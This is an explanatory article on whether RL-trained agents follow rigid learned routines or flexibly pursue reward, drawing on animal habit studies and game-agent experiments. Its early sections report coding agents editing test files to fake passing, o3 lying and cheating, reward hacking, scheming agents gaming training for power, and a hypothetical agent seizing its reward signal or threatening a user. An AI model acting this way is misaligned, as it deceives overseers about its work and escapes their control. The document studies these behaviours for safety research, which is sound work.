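# Rigid routines and flexible reward pursuit in trained AI agents

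## What it means for an AI agent to seek reward rigidly or flexibly

In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores what an AI system does, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make behaviour that earns a high score, or reward, more likely. Developers have long used this method on game-playing programs, and they now use it heavily on language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A system trained this way tends to do things that earned reward in training. It may do them because it learned routines that particular situations trigger, which it follows whether or not they still earn reward, or because it works out what currently earns reward and adjusts its behaviour to match. Researchers disagree about which description fits today's language models better, and the answer matters for predicting what a model will do when nobody is scoring it.

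### Rewards, graders and weights

An *agent* observes the *state* of its environment and takes an *action*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, usually by giving each available action a probability. A *reward* is a number the agent receives after an action. An *episode* is one complete attempt, such as a single game or a coding task from the opening prompt to the final answer. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) sets out the textbook formulation, in which the agent should learn the policy that maximises the expected value of γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …, where rₜ is the reward after step t and γ is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is below 1, later rewards count for less.

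For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. The policy is the model's probability distribution over the next token (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). The reward typically covers the whole answer. The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward, such as a suite of automatic tests or a reward model, which is a second network that predicts human judgments. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apollo Research and OpenAI, also uses "grader" for the scorer in an evaluation or a monitor that watches a model in ordinary use.

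*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives the usual training objective for a language model, which is to find the policy that maximises the average reward r(x, y), minus a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, where x is the prompt and y the model's answer. The model produces y from x, and the training algorithm then uses the reward to change the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how the network responds to any input. So the model normally reads its *context* (the instructions, the files and the output of commands it has run) but not its reward. Changes to the weights carry over into every later episode, while the context ordinarily lasts only as long as the task.

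Once training ends, the weights stop changing and the reward is normally gone. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Steven Byrnes makes this point about examples of OpenAI's o3 model lying and cheating in everyday use. He writes that there is no reinforcement-learning reward in deployment, except perhaps from occasional A/B tests and thumbs-up ratings, which he doubts had anything to do with the cheating. A coding agent working on a customer's software still sees the cue of tests passing or failing, but no reward follows.

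### One edit, two readings

A coding agent whose code fails a test might open the test file, change the expected value to whatever the code returns, and report success. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built *EvilGenie*, a set of programming problems in which an agent can easily edit the test files or write the expected answers into its code. They observed explicit cheating by two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Højmark and colleagues report that when Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks with unit tests as the only check, both learned to modify the test files.

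Suppose that the edit earned full reward many times in training. Training may have left behind a *learned routine*, a behaviour that past reward strengthened, that features of the situation trigger, and that the agent does not revise when it stops earning reward. In this case, a failing test would trigger the edit. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, give the example of a trash-collecting robot that runs a particular grabbing subroutine if its trash detector fires near the centre of its view, a rule that does not mention reward. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026) similarly interprets some odd behaviour in current language models as leftover habits that presumably earned reward in training.

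The agent might instead edit the file because it has inferred that only the test result counts and that doing so is the easiest way to pass. This is *flexible reward pursuit*, behaviour that changes with the agent's current beliefs about what the grader rewards and how to get that reward.

Under training conditions, these two agents look the same to an observer. They make the same edit at the same moment and earn the same reward, which gives training no basis for favouring either. *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay built around a toy mathematical model of training, describes an extreme version of the routine-following agent, in which a model could memorise a look-up table of good actions for every training environment and never represent reward at all.

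Rigid and flexible agents behave differently when circumstances change. Suppose the prompt warns an agent that a person will now read every change and reject any solution that touches a test file. A flexible agent leaves the file alone, while a rigid one keeps editing it. Psychologists test animals in a similar way with outcome devaluation. They make the outcome of a trained action worthless, then check, without giving feedback, whether the animal still performs the action. A single test like this can mislead, because training may have taught the agent a second routine of avoiding test files whenever the prompt contains such a warning.

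### Means, target and context

"Flexible" can mean several things here, and an argument about one of them easily turns into an argument about another.

One way an agent can be flexible is in the *means* it uses to get reward. If the test file is made read-only, an agent that has only the edit routine tries the edit and gets stuck. A more resourceful agent writes the expected outputs into its code or tampers with the program that runs the tests. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of some well-known arguments about AI risk, gives a similar example of a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If the rat is placed six steps away and still walks three steps and paws the air, its behaviour was rote. If it walks six steps and presses the lever, it helps to describe the rat as pursuing a goal.

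Flexibility about the *target*, such as dropping the score when no score exists, is different from flexibility about how to reach it. The essay separates the two by distinguishing "internal coherence", a stable end that the behaviour serves, from "behavioral flexibility", skill in getting round obstacles to an end. A cactus has internal coherence without behavioral flexibility. Its spines serve survival by keeping herbivores off, but it grows them even in a greenhouse. Conversely, a system whose goals kept changing might still be very good at reaching each of them.

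An agent can be flexible in how it pursues a goal but rigid about the goal itself. After training, the coding agent might work for a user who wants working software, with no grader scoring the results, and still go to great lengths to make the tests pass. It finds the file locked, looks for a way around the lock, and finally patches the test runner. It adapts to each obstacle, but it is pursuing a goal left over from training that no longer earns reward.

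It is harder to say what an agent that pursued the grader's approval would do in the same situation. Højmark and colleagues point out that grader approval is undefined when no grader is present. They also note that a model can be wrong about whether anyone is grading it, and that current models' written reasoning shows such mistakes. An elaborate and pointless hack in ordinary use is therefore equally consistent with a fixed target and with a flexible agent that falsely believes it is being graded. An agent that always wants the grader's approval also has a fixed target, though a more abstract one. The concrete things it does to win that approval change, and experimenters can hope to observe those changes.

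A model might rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders on tasks that resemble its training. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs, and don't label whole models. Mallen and Shlegeris distinguish two kinds of motivation that both look intermittent from the outside. A sparse motivation is one that the agent always has but can only sometimes act on. For example, an agent may always care about passing tests, including erroneous ones, but have occasion to act on this only when a task contains an erroneous test. A context-dependent motivation is one that the agent has only in certain settings. Their example is a model from Anthropic's research that cared about gaming the reward in coding contexts but behaved well in chat.

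The trigger for reward seeking can also be more rigid than the reward seeking itself. An agent might respond out of habit to anything that looks like a coding task, but do so by searching carefully and quite flexibly for what the grader rewards.

### Wasps, real and proverbial

Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, calls rigid systems "sphex-ish", after the Sphex wasp. A sphex-ish system looks goal-directed, but its behaviour comes from brittle heuristics that stop serving the apparent goal when the inputs change slightly. A flexible system adjusts to new circumstances and keeps promoting the goal.

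The word comes from a story that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made famous. A *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, and goes inside to inspect. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to inspect again. One wasp did this forty times in a row without ever pulling the cricket straight in.

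In *The Sphex story*, Keijzer (2013) went back to the sources and found the wasps' behavior much less remarkable than in the popular version, which Keijzer calls "misleadingly one-sided". Henri Fabre, the French naturalist who reported the forty repetitions in 1879, also tested another colony of the same species, where wasps learned after a few rounds to drag the cricket straight in. In a 1985 study, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve repeated the nest visit every time, ten broke the loop, and the others gave up searching or did not finish for other reasons. Brockmann thought the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, since prey can lodge in the nest if the wasp pulls it in backwards.

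Carlsmith uses the word but not the anecdote, so this does his argument little harm. If anything, the real wasps fit his argument better than the proverbial one, because he thinks the distinction is a spectrum with humans somewhere in the middle. People can reason through a task they have never seen, but they also grab a cookie as they pass the jar without having decided to. A bond trader's rules of thumb may work better than explicit reasoning in the bond market and fail in crypto. AlphaStar, a program DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, handles some kinds of variety in a way that reliably helps it win, but it remains brittle in other respects.

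Carlsmith notes in a footnote that behaviour on autopilot need not be sphexish, meaning rigidly routine. An agent that writes out no reasoning may still respond to every relevant change in what earns reward, so a lack of visible reasoning is weak evidence of a rigid routine.

### Foresight and the reward process

*Physics of RL* contrasts taking actions that lead to high reward with thinking about the grading process and optimising for it. In the comments, Byrnes objected that this conflates two distinctions. One is whether the system plans with foresight. The other is whether it treats the grading process as a part of the world it could act on, or behaves as if that process were fixed and out of reach. His example, which he calls a caricature, is a health assistant whose reward depends on its user's heart rate, sleep and step count.

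| | Reward process as part of the world | Reward process as fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Foresight** | The agent plans a takeover, seizes its own reward signal and sets it as high as it will go | The agent plans ahead to force the user into endless cardio training |
| **No foresight** | The policy tampers with its reward a little, at random; training reinforces this until the tampering is reliable | The policy games the health measures a little, at random; training reinforces this until it reliably threatens the user into exercising |

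The bottom row helps explain the agent that edits tests. A test suite is part of the grader, so editing it is tampering with the reward process, but the agent may have learned to do it without foresight, after a stray edit happened to increase its reward. An agent that writes the expected answers into its code may have planned this in advance, even though it leaves the grader unchanged. The top right-hand cell shows that an agent can also plan skilfully without aiming at reward itself. Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that an agent that plans ahead generally has a goal, and that this goal is generally not to maximise its reward signal.

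### Hacking, seeking, and seeking for a purpose

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well by a route the designers did not intend. *Reward-seeking*, as Højmark and colleagues define it, is the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Byrnes would limit "reward hacking" to cheating that earns reward in training, so he objects to using the term for o3's behaviour in everyday use. Someone replying to him suggested "specification gaming" for such cases, because a language model can also learn from its prompt what a task demands.

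Reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of a model that always adds a marker telling the test program to skip difficult tests. This is a hack, but a narrow heuristic can produce it without any reasoning about reward. A reward-seeker, meanwhile, may behave impeccably as long as it believes that doing so scores well. Højmark and colleagues still expect that a model that carries out sophisticated hacks across many kinds of task is more likely to be seeking reward broadly.

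Reward-seekers also differ in why they want reward. A *terminal* reward-seeker treats the grader's approval as an end in itself. An *instrumental* one wants approval as a means to something else, such as keeping developers from modifying it or gaining influence later. In the summary of his report, Carlsmith reserves "schemer" for an AI that games its training to gain power for itself or other AIs. Such an agent must be flexible in a strong sense, because its good behaviour depends on what it expects to gain from it, and it must be ready to abandon that behaviour when its expectations change.

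While a grader is present, terminal and instrumental seekers both do what they believe it rewards, and the definition that Højmark and colleagues use deliberately covers both. Their behavior should diverge once the grader no longer has power over them, because the instrumental seeker then has no reason to keep pleasing it. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an experiment that could reveal a related difference sooner, in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. A model that wants reward accepts, even if it knows that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that cares more about keeping its influence after training refuses in order to hide its motives, so it looks better behaved on this test than the model that accepts.

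## Habits and goal-directed action in animals and simple learning algorithms

Psychologists call a hungry rat's lever pressing goal-directed if the rat presses because it expects and wants food, and habitual if the sight of the lever triggers the press. An observer cannot tell the two apart while the food keeps coming and the rat stays hungry, just as an observer of training could not distinguish the two kinds of coding agent. Animal researchers have worked on this problem since the early 1980s and still disagree about what a habit is.

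### Devaluing the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them another type regardless of what they did. They then gave an experimental group an aversion to the food from the lever, and a control group an aversion to the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion without involving the lever, by letting an animal eat the food and then making the animal nauseous with lithium chloride. When the rats could press the lever again, but no longer got food for it, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

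No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not press, taste the food, and learn afresh that pressing leads to something unpleasant. The experimental rats must instead have combined two things they had learned separately, that the lever produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. The control group rules out the explanation that having been ill makes rats press less. Adams and Dickinson also confirmed afterwards that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

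In 1982 Adams reported that rats press a lever less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing for it after extensive training, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) recount in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*.

These well-trained rats can learn that the food is bad and still press the lever. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats given amphetamine before training pressed just as much after the food was devalued, but they went less often to the magazine, the tray where the food arrives. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to avoid a sucrose pellet kept pressing for it as long as no pellets came. When the experimenters delivered pellets again, these rats pressed less than rats without the aversion. Direct experience of a bad outcome can evidently weaken a habit even when learning elsewhere that the outcome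 is bad does not.

### How much training makes a habit

Long training doesn't always have this effect. Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite of Adams's result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats trained to press a lever for alcohol for 50 sessions, or for at least 100, still pressed less once they had been given free access to it. Habits can also form quickly. The rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* were sensitive to devaluation after one session but had lost that sensitivity by the sixth. Their lever slid into the cage at the start of every trial, which made it a conspicuous cue to press.

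Dickinson's 1985 explanation fits much of this. He proposed that whether an animal acts out of habit depends on whether it still experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. A well-trained rat presses at a fast, steady rate, so it rarely finds out what happens when it slows down. The reward schedule matters for the same reason. Pressing faster brings more food if the lever delivers it after a certain number of presses, but hardly any more if the lever delivers it only once some time has passed, so habits form more readily on the timed schedule. The alcohol rats were rewarded by the number of presses, which may be why they stayed flexible for so long.

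Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, explains habit formation mainly in terms of attention. An action receives less attention and becomes a habit once cues in the environment predict its reward well. Uncertainty about the reward prevents this. Bouton also reports that unexpected rewards or a change of context can restore goal-directed control, so an animal acting out of habit may still have the knowledge it needs to act differently.

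### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Unlike devaluation, *contingency degradation* leaves the food's value unchanged and alters whether pressing affects the animal's chance of getting it. The experimenter adds free food to the earned food until the animal would do just as well by waiting. Psychologists measure the connection between pressing and food with ΔP, the probability of the outcome when the animal acts minus its probability when it doesn't. If pressing brings food 60% of the time and waiting never does, ΔP is 0.6. If free food then arrives 60% of the time without a press, ΔP falls to zero. A goal-directed animal should then stop pressing, while a habitual one should continue.

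Some experiments on people only weaken the connection between responding and reward, such as by lowering ΔP from 0.6 to 0.3, and count continued responding as a sign of habit. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* objects that if responding has no downside, responding at the old rate is still the best policy as long as ΔP is above zero. The same objection would apply to calling it a habit when a coding agent goes on editing test files after reviewers have begun to catch half of its edits. If an edit still raises the agent's chance of passing and failed attempts are not penalised, an agent that reasoned carefully would also persist.

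### Stored values and planning

The standard computational account comes from Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan, who in 2005 matched habits to model-free reinforcement learning and goal-directed action to model-based reinforcement learning. A *model-free* agent stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, which estimates the reward that will follow. After every action it corrects the estimate:

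Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action available there. As before, γ discounts later rewards. The bracketed term is the difference between what happened and what the stored value predicted, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference a single experience corrects. The agent stores a number for how well pressing a lever has turned out, but not what the lever delivered.

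A *model-based* agent stores T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s′), the reward in that state. It computes the value of an action when it has to choose, by summing over the possible next states:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a)[R(s′) + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Planning with a model takes more computation than model-free choice, which only requires looking up a stored value. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) note in *Predictive representations* that a standard method of solving the Bellman equation for every state takes a number of steps per round proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Doubling the number of states therefore quadruples the work. But a model-free agent has more to correct when something changes. A blocked route alters one entry in a model, while it may make the stored value of every action that used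 to lead down that route wrong.

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that the brain both plans and uses stored values, and that the system with the less uncertain estimates controls the action. Early in training this favours planning, because a few observations are enough to build a usable model, while stored values need many repetitions to become reliable. But long chains of prediction are hard to compute accurately, and practice does little to remove the resulting errors. After long experience of a stable environment, stored values therefore become more reliable than planning and control the action, which would explain the behaviour of Adams's overtrained rats.

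In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011) base the choice between the habitual and goal-directed systems on whether a more accurate answer is worth the time it takes. They tested their model on a simulated version of the rat experiment, in which pressing the lever and then entering the magazine earned a reward of 1 until poison changed the food's value to −1.

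Rats in mazes also seem to shift from planning to habit and back. Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023), in *Navigation through the complex world*, describe a task in which a rat runs down a central track and turns left or right for food. At first it pauses at the junction and turns its head one way and then the other, as if weighing the options. With experience, the pauses disappear and it runs the same path every time. When the experimenters change the rule without any signal, for instance by rewarding right turns instead of left, the pauses return, then fade again once the rat has learned the new rule.

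There is also an intermediate kind of agent, which stores predictions about where it will end up. Its *successor representation* M(s, s̃) is the number of future visits to state s̃ that it expects if it starts from s and behaves as usual, with later visits discounted. It gets the value of a state by multiplying each expected number of visits by the current reward there and adding up the results:

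V(s) = Σ M(s, s̃) R(s̃), or V = M·R for short

The agent learns M with an update of the same form as the model-free rule, but with visits in place of rewards. It stores rewards in a separate list, which it can revise without changing M.

### Two levers

Suppose that lever A opens a left-hand hatch with food worth 10 behind it, and lever B opens a right-hand hatch with a drink worth 6. Let γ be 1, so that delayed rewards are not discounted, and let α be 0.1. Each agent picks the lever with the higher value, so after long training all three press A. The model-free agent has stored Q(A) = 10 and Q(B) = 6, along with values of 10 and 6 for going through the two hatches. The model-based agent has stored the chains "A, left hatch, food" and "B, right hatch, drink", plus the rewards for the food and the drink. The successor agent has stored the same two rewards, and also that pressing A leads to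 one visit to the food and none to the drink, and that pressing B does the reverse.

Now the agent eats some of the food elsewhere and falls ill, so the reward for food drops to 0. The model-based agent follows the chain from A to the food, gets 0, compares this with 6, and presses B. The successor agent computes 1 × 0 + 0 × 6 = 0 for A and also presses B. The model-free agent updates Q(A) only when it presses A, so Q(A) is still 10 and the agent presses A.

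If the worthless food keeps arriving, the model-free agent learns slowly, because the lever's value starts to fall only after the hatch's value has fallen. After one press, the value of the left hatch is 9 while Q(A) is still 10. After two presses, Q(A) is 9.9. It first falls below 6 on the fourteenth press, and the agent then switches. A test without any food would lower Q(A) in the same way, since the rule treats an unrewarded press as a reward of 0. This is another reason to compare animals whose food has been devalued with a control group, and not just check whether pressing declines.

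In the other change, the food is worth 10 again, but the left hatch is now empty. The experimenter repeatedly puts the agent directly in front of the open hatch, without letting it press a lever, until it has fully learned that there is nothing inside. The model-based agent now has the chain "A, left hatch, nothing", so it values A at 0 and presses B. The model-free agent has learned that the hatch is worth 0, but Q(A) is still 10, so it presses A. The successor agent also presses A. It has learned that the hatch no longer leads to food, but it stores the prediction that A leads to food as a separate number, which is still 1, so it values A at 1 × 10 = 10. These last two agents need five presses of A before its value drops below 6, to about 5.9.

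| Agent | First choice after the food becomes worthless | First choice after the left hatch turns out to be empty |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | A | A |
| Successor representation | B | A |
| Model-based | B | B |

Mugan and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms, writing that a successor representation responds quickly when rewards change but slowly when the consequences of actions change. The separate visits to the hatch expose the difference. If pressing A were the only way to discover that the hatch was empty, even the model-based agent would have to press it at least once.

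### Five attempts to overtrain people

If practice turns actions into habits, people who practise a task for longer should be less sensitive to devaluation of the reward. Only one experiment had found this when de Wit and colleagues wrote their paper. In that experiment, from 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained volunteers to press keys for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Volunteers who had trained for three days were less sensitive to the change than those who had trained for one. Between 2011 and 2016 de Wit and colleagues tried five times to get a similar effect and failed each time.

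In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals, with either 2 or 33 training trials for each warning signal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Responses to that wrist's signal fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other wrist's signal, and the longer training made no significant difference. In a version with unpleasant noises, 72 people had 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal, and the effect of training came closer to significance (p = 0.062). But the people with the most training were, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than those with 48 trials. Another 43 people learned which key earned which type of coin, then heard that a stock market crash had made some of the coins worthless. They adjusted their responses equally well whether they had seen a signal 32 or 160 times.

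The remaining two experiments copied the 2009 procedure, with 64 people in New York and 51 in Amsterdam. The three-day groups pressed about 8,600 and 11,400 times on average, and the one-day groups about 1,900 and 2,100, but the three-day groups were just as sensitive to devaluation. In the coin experiment and each of these two replications, the data favoured no effect of training by a factor of roughly 4, which counts as moderate evidence.

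In all five of De Wit and colleagues' experiments, people kept responding to some extent for devalued outcomes, as they would if they had formed habits, but more practice did not make them do it more. De Wit and colleagues suggest that the training may have been too short, and cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new habit, with a range from 18 to 254. The 2009 volunteers also did the task inside a noisy brain scanner, and stress may have made it harder for them to override a habit.

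Later experiments suggest that practice does strengthen automatic responses in people, but that people suppress them when they have time to think. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes a study by Hardwick and colleagues in which people practised four signal-response pairings for either one session or four days, then had to change two of them. Those with more practice made more habitual errors, but only when they had very little time to prepare.

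Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, moved the task out of the laboratory. People played a phone game in which they could look for gold, worth real money, at any time of day. On the third day for some and the tenth for others, the warehouse filled up, making any more gold useless, while each visit to the game still cost a little. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that visits fell to about 12% of the previous day's level after short training, and to about 23% and 28% in two groups with long training. The smaller drop after long training is the effect that de Wit and colleagues were looking for, though it is somewhat fragile. An index of how far each individual adapted was nearly the same after short and long training (0.47 and 0.45). An exploratory analysis suggested that the long-training groups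 contained a mixture of habitual and goal-directed players.

### Habits without values

Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig reject the idea that habits consist of stored values. In a 2019 paper they proposed that repeating an action is enough to make it more likely, whether or not it was rewarded. According to The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), their support came from a computer simulation, not animal experiments. In a separate chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, which adjusts actions to past reward, fits badly with a long tradition in psychology that treats habits as the product of repetition alone. That idea goes back to Edward Thorndike's law of exercise, which holds that people tend to repeat what they have done before. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias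 in a sequential decision-making task*, this law is much less well known than his law of effect, which holds that animals repeat actions that are rewarded and which became a foundation of reinforcement learning.

A simple rule of this kind gives each action in a situation a habit strength H, which does not depend on reward. H moves a fraction of the way towards 1 when the agent takes that action and towards 0 when it takes a different one. In the lever example, if the worthless food keeps arriving, each press of A lowers the model-free value Q(A) but raises the habit strength H(A). The model-free agent therefore eventually switches to B, whereas a pure repetition habit fades only if something else makes the agent choose B often enough.

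Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested the idea on people, using tasks that varied how often they chose an option separately from how much it was rewarded. One task had no external reward. The more often people had chosen an option in training, the stronger their habit was in the later test. This frequency-based measure of habit had little relation to the value-based measures, and results from the different laboratory tests of habit were inconsistent with one another.

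Equating habits with model-free learning has a related problem. Psychologists often use a two-stage choice task with drifting rewards to estimate how much someone relies on model-based and model-free learning. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which a higher model-based score predicted greater sensitivity to devaluation, as expected, but the model-free score was unrelated to it. If persistence after devaluation came from stored values, people with higher model-free scores should persist more.

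The value-free account has its own difficulty explaining why rats slowed down when the bad pellets came back. The model-free rule predicts this slowdown directly. If habits ignore reward, goal-directed control must have taken over once the rats had tasted the pellets again, which is possible but needs separate evidence.

### Interpreting a devaluation result

An animal that stops working for a devalued outcome before it has had any new feedback must have linked the action to its outcome and the outcome to its current value. Stored action values or repetition alone cannot explain the change. But the animal need not have planned, since the successor agent in the lever example switches as promptly as the model-based one. To tell these two agents apart, an experimenter has to change what the actions lead to as well as what the outcomes are worth.

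Persistence is harder to interpret because the devaluation may not have worked. *The evaluation of devaluation* warns that researchers can then mistake goal-directed actions for habits. Eder and Dignath (2019), who review related experiments in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, found that weak devaluation, such as letting people eat their fill of a snack, did not affect their responses to cues, while strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them. Researchers therefore need a separate check that the outcome has lost its value, such as the magazine visits in the amphetamine study.

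Even when the check succeeds, the test can't distinguish persistence caused by a strong habit from persistence caused by weak goal-directed control. De Wit and colleagues raise this problem in discussing people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who often keep responding after the outcome is devalued. Researchers had read this as a sign of excessive habit formation, but brain imaging pointed to a fault in goal-directed control.

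An action can also be automatic and still serve a goal. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* (Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood, 2021) describes the view that practice joins single actions into chunks. For example, a regular tea drinker decides to make tea, and putting the teabag in the pot then triggers pouring the water without another decision. If an experimenter changes something halfway through, the tea drinker may look rigid, even though a goal started the sequence.

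A single system can produce both habitual and goal-directed behaviour, so a mixture of the two does not show that there are two separate systems. *Habits and Goals in Synergy* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot in which one policy network produced both. The network received a signal called an intention. When the researchers drew the intention at random, without reference to any goal, the robot acted out of habit. When the robot inferred the intention from a goal, the same network steered it to that goal without additional training. Mixed results from devaluation experiments on language models would not show separate systems either, because one set of weights produces every answer.

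## What agents trained in games learned

Like the model-free agent in the lever example, many game-playing agents learn through model-free algorithms, but they use a neural network instead of storing a value for each action. The algorithm makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, but it doesn't specify how the network computes a move from the screen image. Some networks trained this way learned rigid routines, while others learned to plan, or to work out during play where the reward was.

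### Memorised moves and a shifted paddle

For years researchers compared learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games. In the original version, the same series of actions always produced the same game, so a program could score well by memorising a good series and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) demonstrates this with the Brute, a program that replays the best series it has found so far and occasionally tries a random move. On the game Asterix, the Brute averaged 6,909 points, while DQN, a neural network trained with a model-free algorithm, averaged 3,501.

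The remedy was *sticky actions*, which give the game a 25% chance at each step of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. The Brute's average on Asterix then fell to 308, while DQN's fell only to 3,123. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for such experiments, uses sticky actions by default.

Sticky actions expose an agent that ignores what it sees, but not one that follows a learned routine when it sees a particular trigger, as a coding agent might when a test fails. This is because the trigger still appears on the screen and the agent still responds to it. DQN's resilience to sticky actions therefore doesn't rule out a good deal of rigidity.

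Moving things around on the screen is a harder test. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. They then raised the paddle by a few pixels and tested the agents without further training. Agents trained with A3C, a model-free algorithm, averaged 0.60 points per episode when they saw only the image, and 11.10 when they also received the positions of objects. Their own system, which learns cause-and-effect rules and plans with them, averaged 41.42. The A3C scores varied enormously between episodes, and the size of the drop is unknown because there is no A3C score for the ordinary game.

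Another of their experiments tested what the agents were aiming for. In training, the bricks were in random positions, and six colours earned a point while two lost one. In the test, all the bricks that earned points were on one side of the screen. A3C showed no preference for that side, although it had trained on these colours until its performance levelled off.

### A coin at the end of the level

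An agent can also remain skilled in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

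An agent may get the coin without having learned to pursue it, because coins often lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later experiment in which an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also varied how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. When just 2% of levels did, agents became much more likely to go for the coin, and higher percentages helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins placed anywhere. By contrast, agents trained to find cheese in the top right-hand corner of a maze kept using the corner as a guide until Langosco and colleagues had spread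 the cheese over quite a large region. This may be because going to the corner still works fairly well when the cheese is nearby, whereas running right clearly fails when the coin is at the start of a level.

To separate a misdirected agent from one that has merely memorised its moves, they compare two explanations of the path τ that it takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

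p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

Here η is the probability assigned to each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. If the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the first formula, it is pursuing some goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues tested the formulas on artificial paths through a 20-by-20 grid. The formulas gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal explained paths that headed efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so it is more useful for clarifying the distinction than for testing real agents.

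The CoinRun network had two outputs, a policy that chose the moves and a *critic* that predicted future reward. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was touching the end wall, and the coin's presence had no discernible effect on its predictions. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An agent steered by the critic would have stopped at the wall, but the policy ran on through it all 114 times the agent got there. The critic and the policy had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

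Even the agents that learned to find the coin were not pursuing reward itself. They had no memory, and their only input was the picture on the screen. If the coin had stopped giving reward, they would have kept collecting it, because nothing they could observe would have changed. CoinRun shows which target an agent learns to pursue when several fit its training equally well, but not whether the agent would follow the reward to a new target.

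### Learning without changing the weights

An agent must be able to detect the reward to follow it. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) gave a network its last action and last reward as inputs. The network was *recurrent*, meaning that its activity carried over from one step to the next and served as a memory. They trained it with a model-free algorithm on a long series of related tasks, then froze the weights, so any later learning had to take place in the network's activity.

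In one task, a network chose among eleven options on each of five turns. Nine of the first ten options gave a reward of 1 and the other gave 5, and the position of the 5 changed in every episode. The eleventh option gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount indicated where the 5 was. On the first turn, a blind guess among the first ten yielded 1.4 on average, while the eleventh option yielded only 0.55. The trained network accepted the lower reward to locate the 5, then collected 5 on each of the remaining turns.

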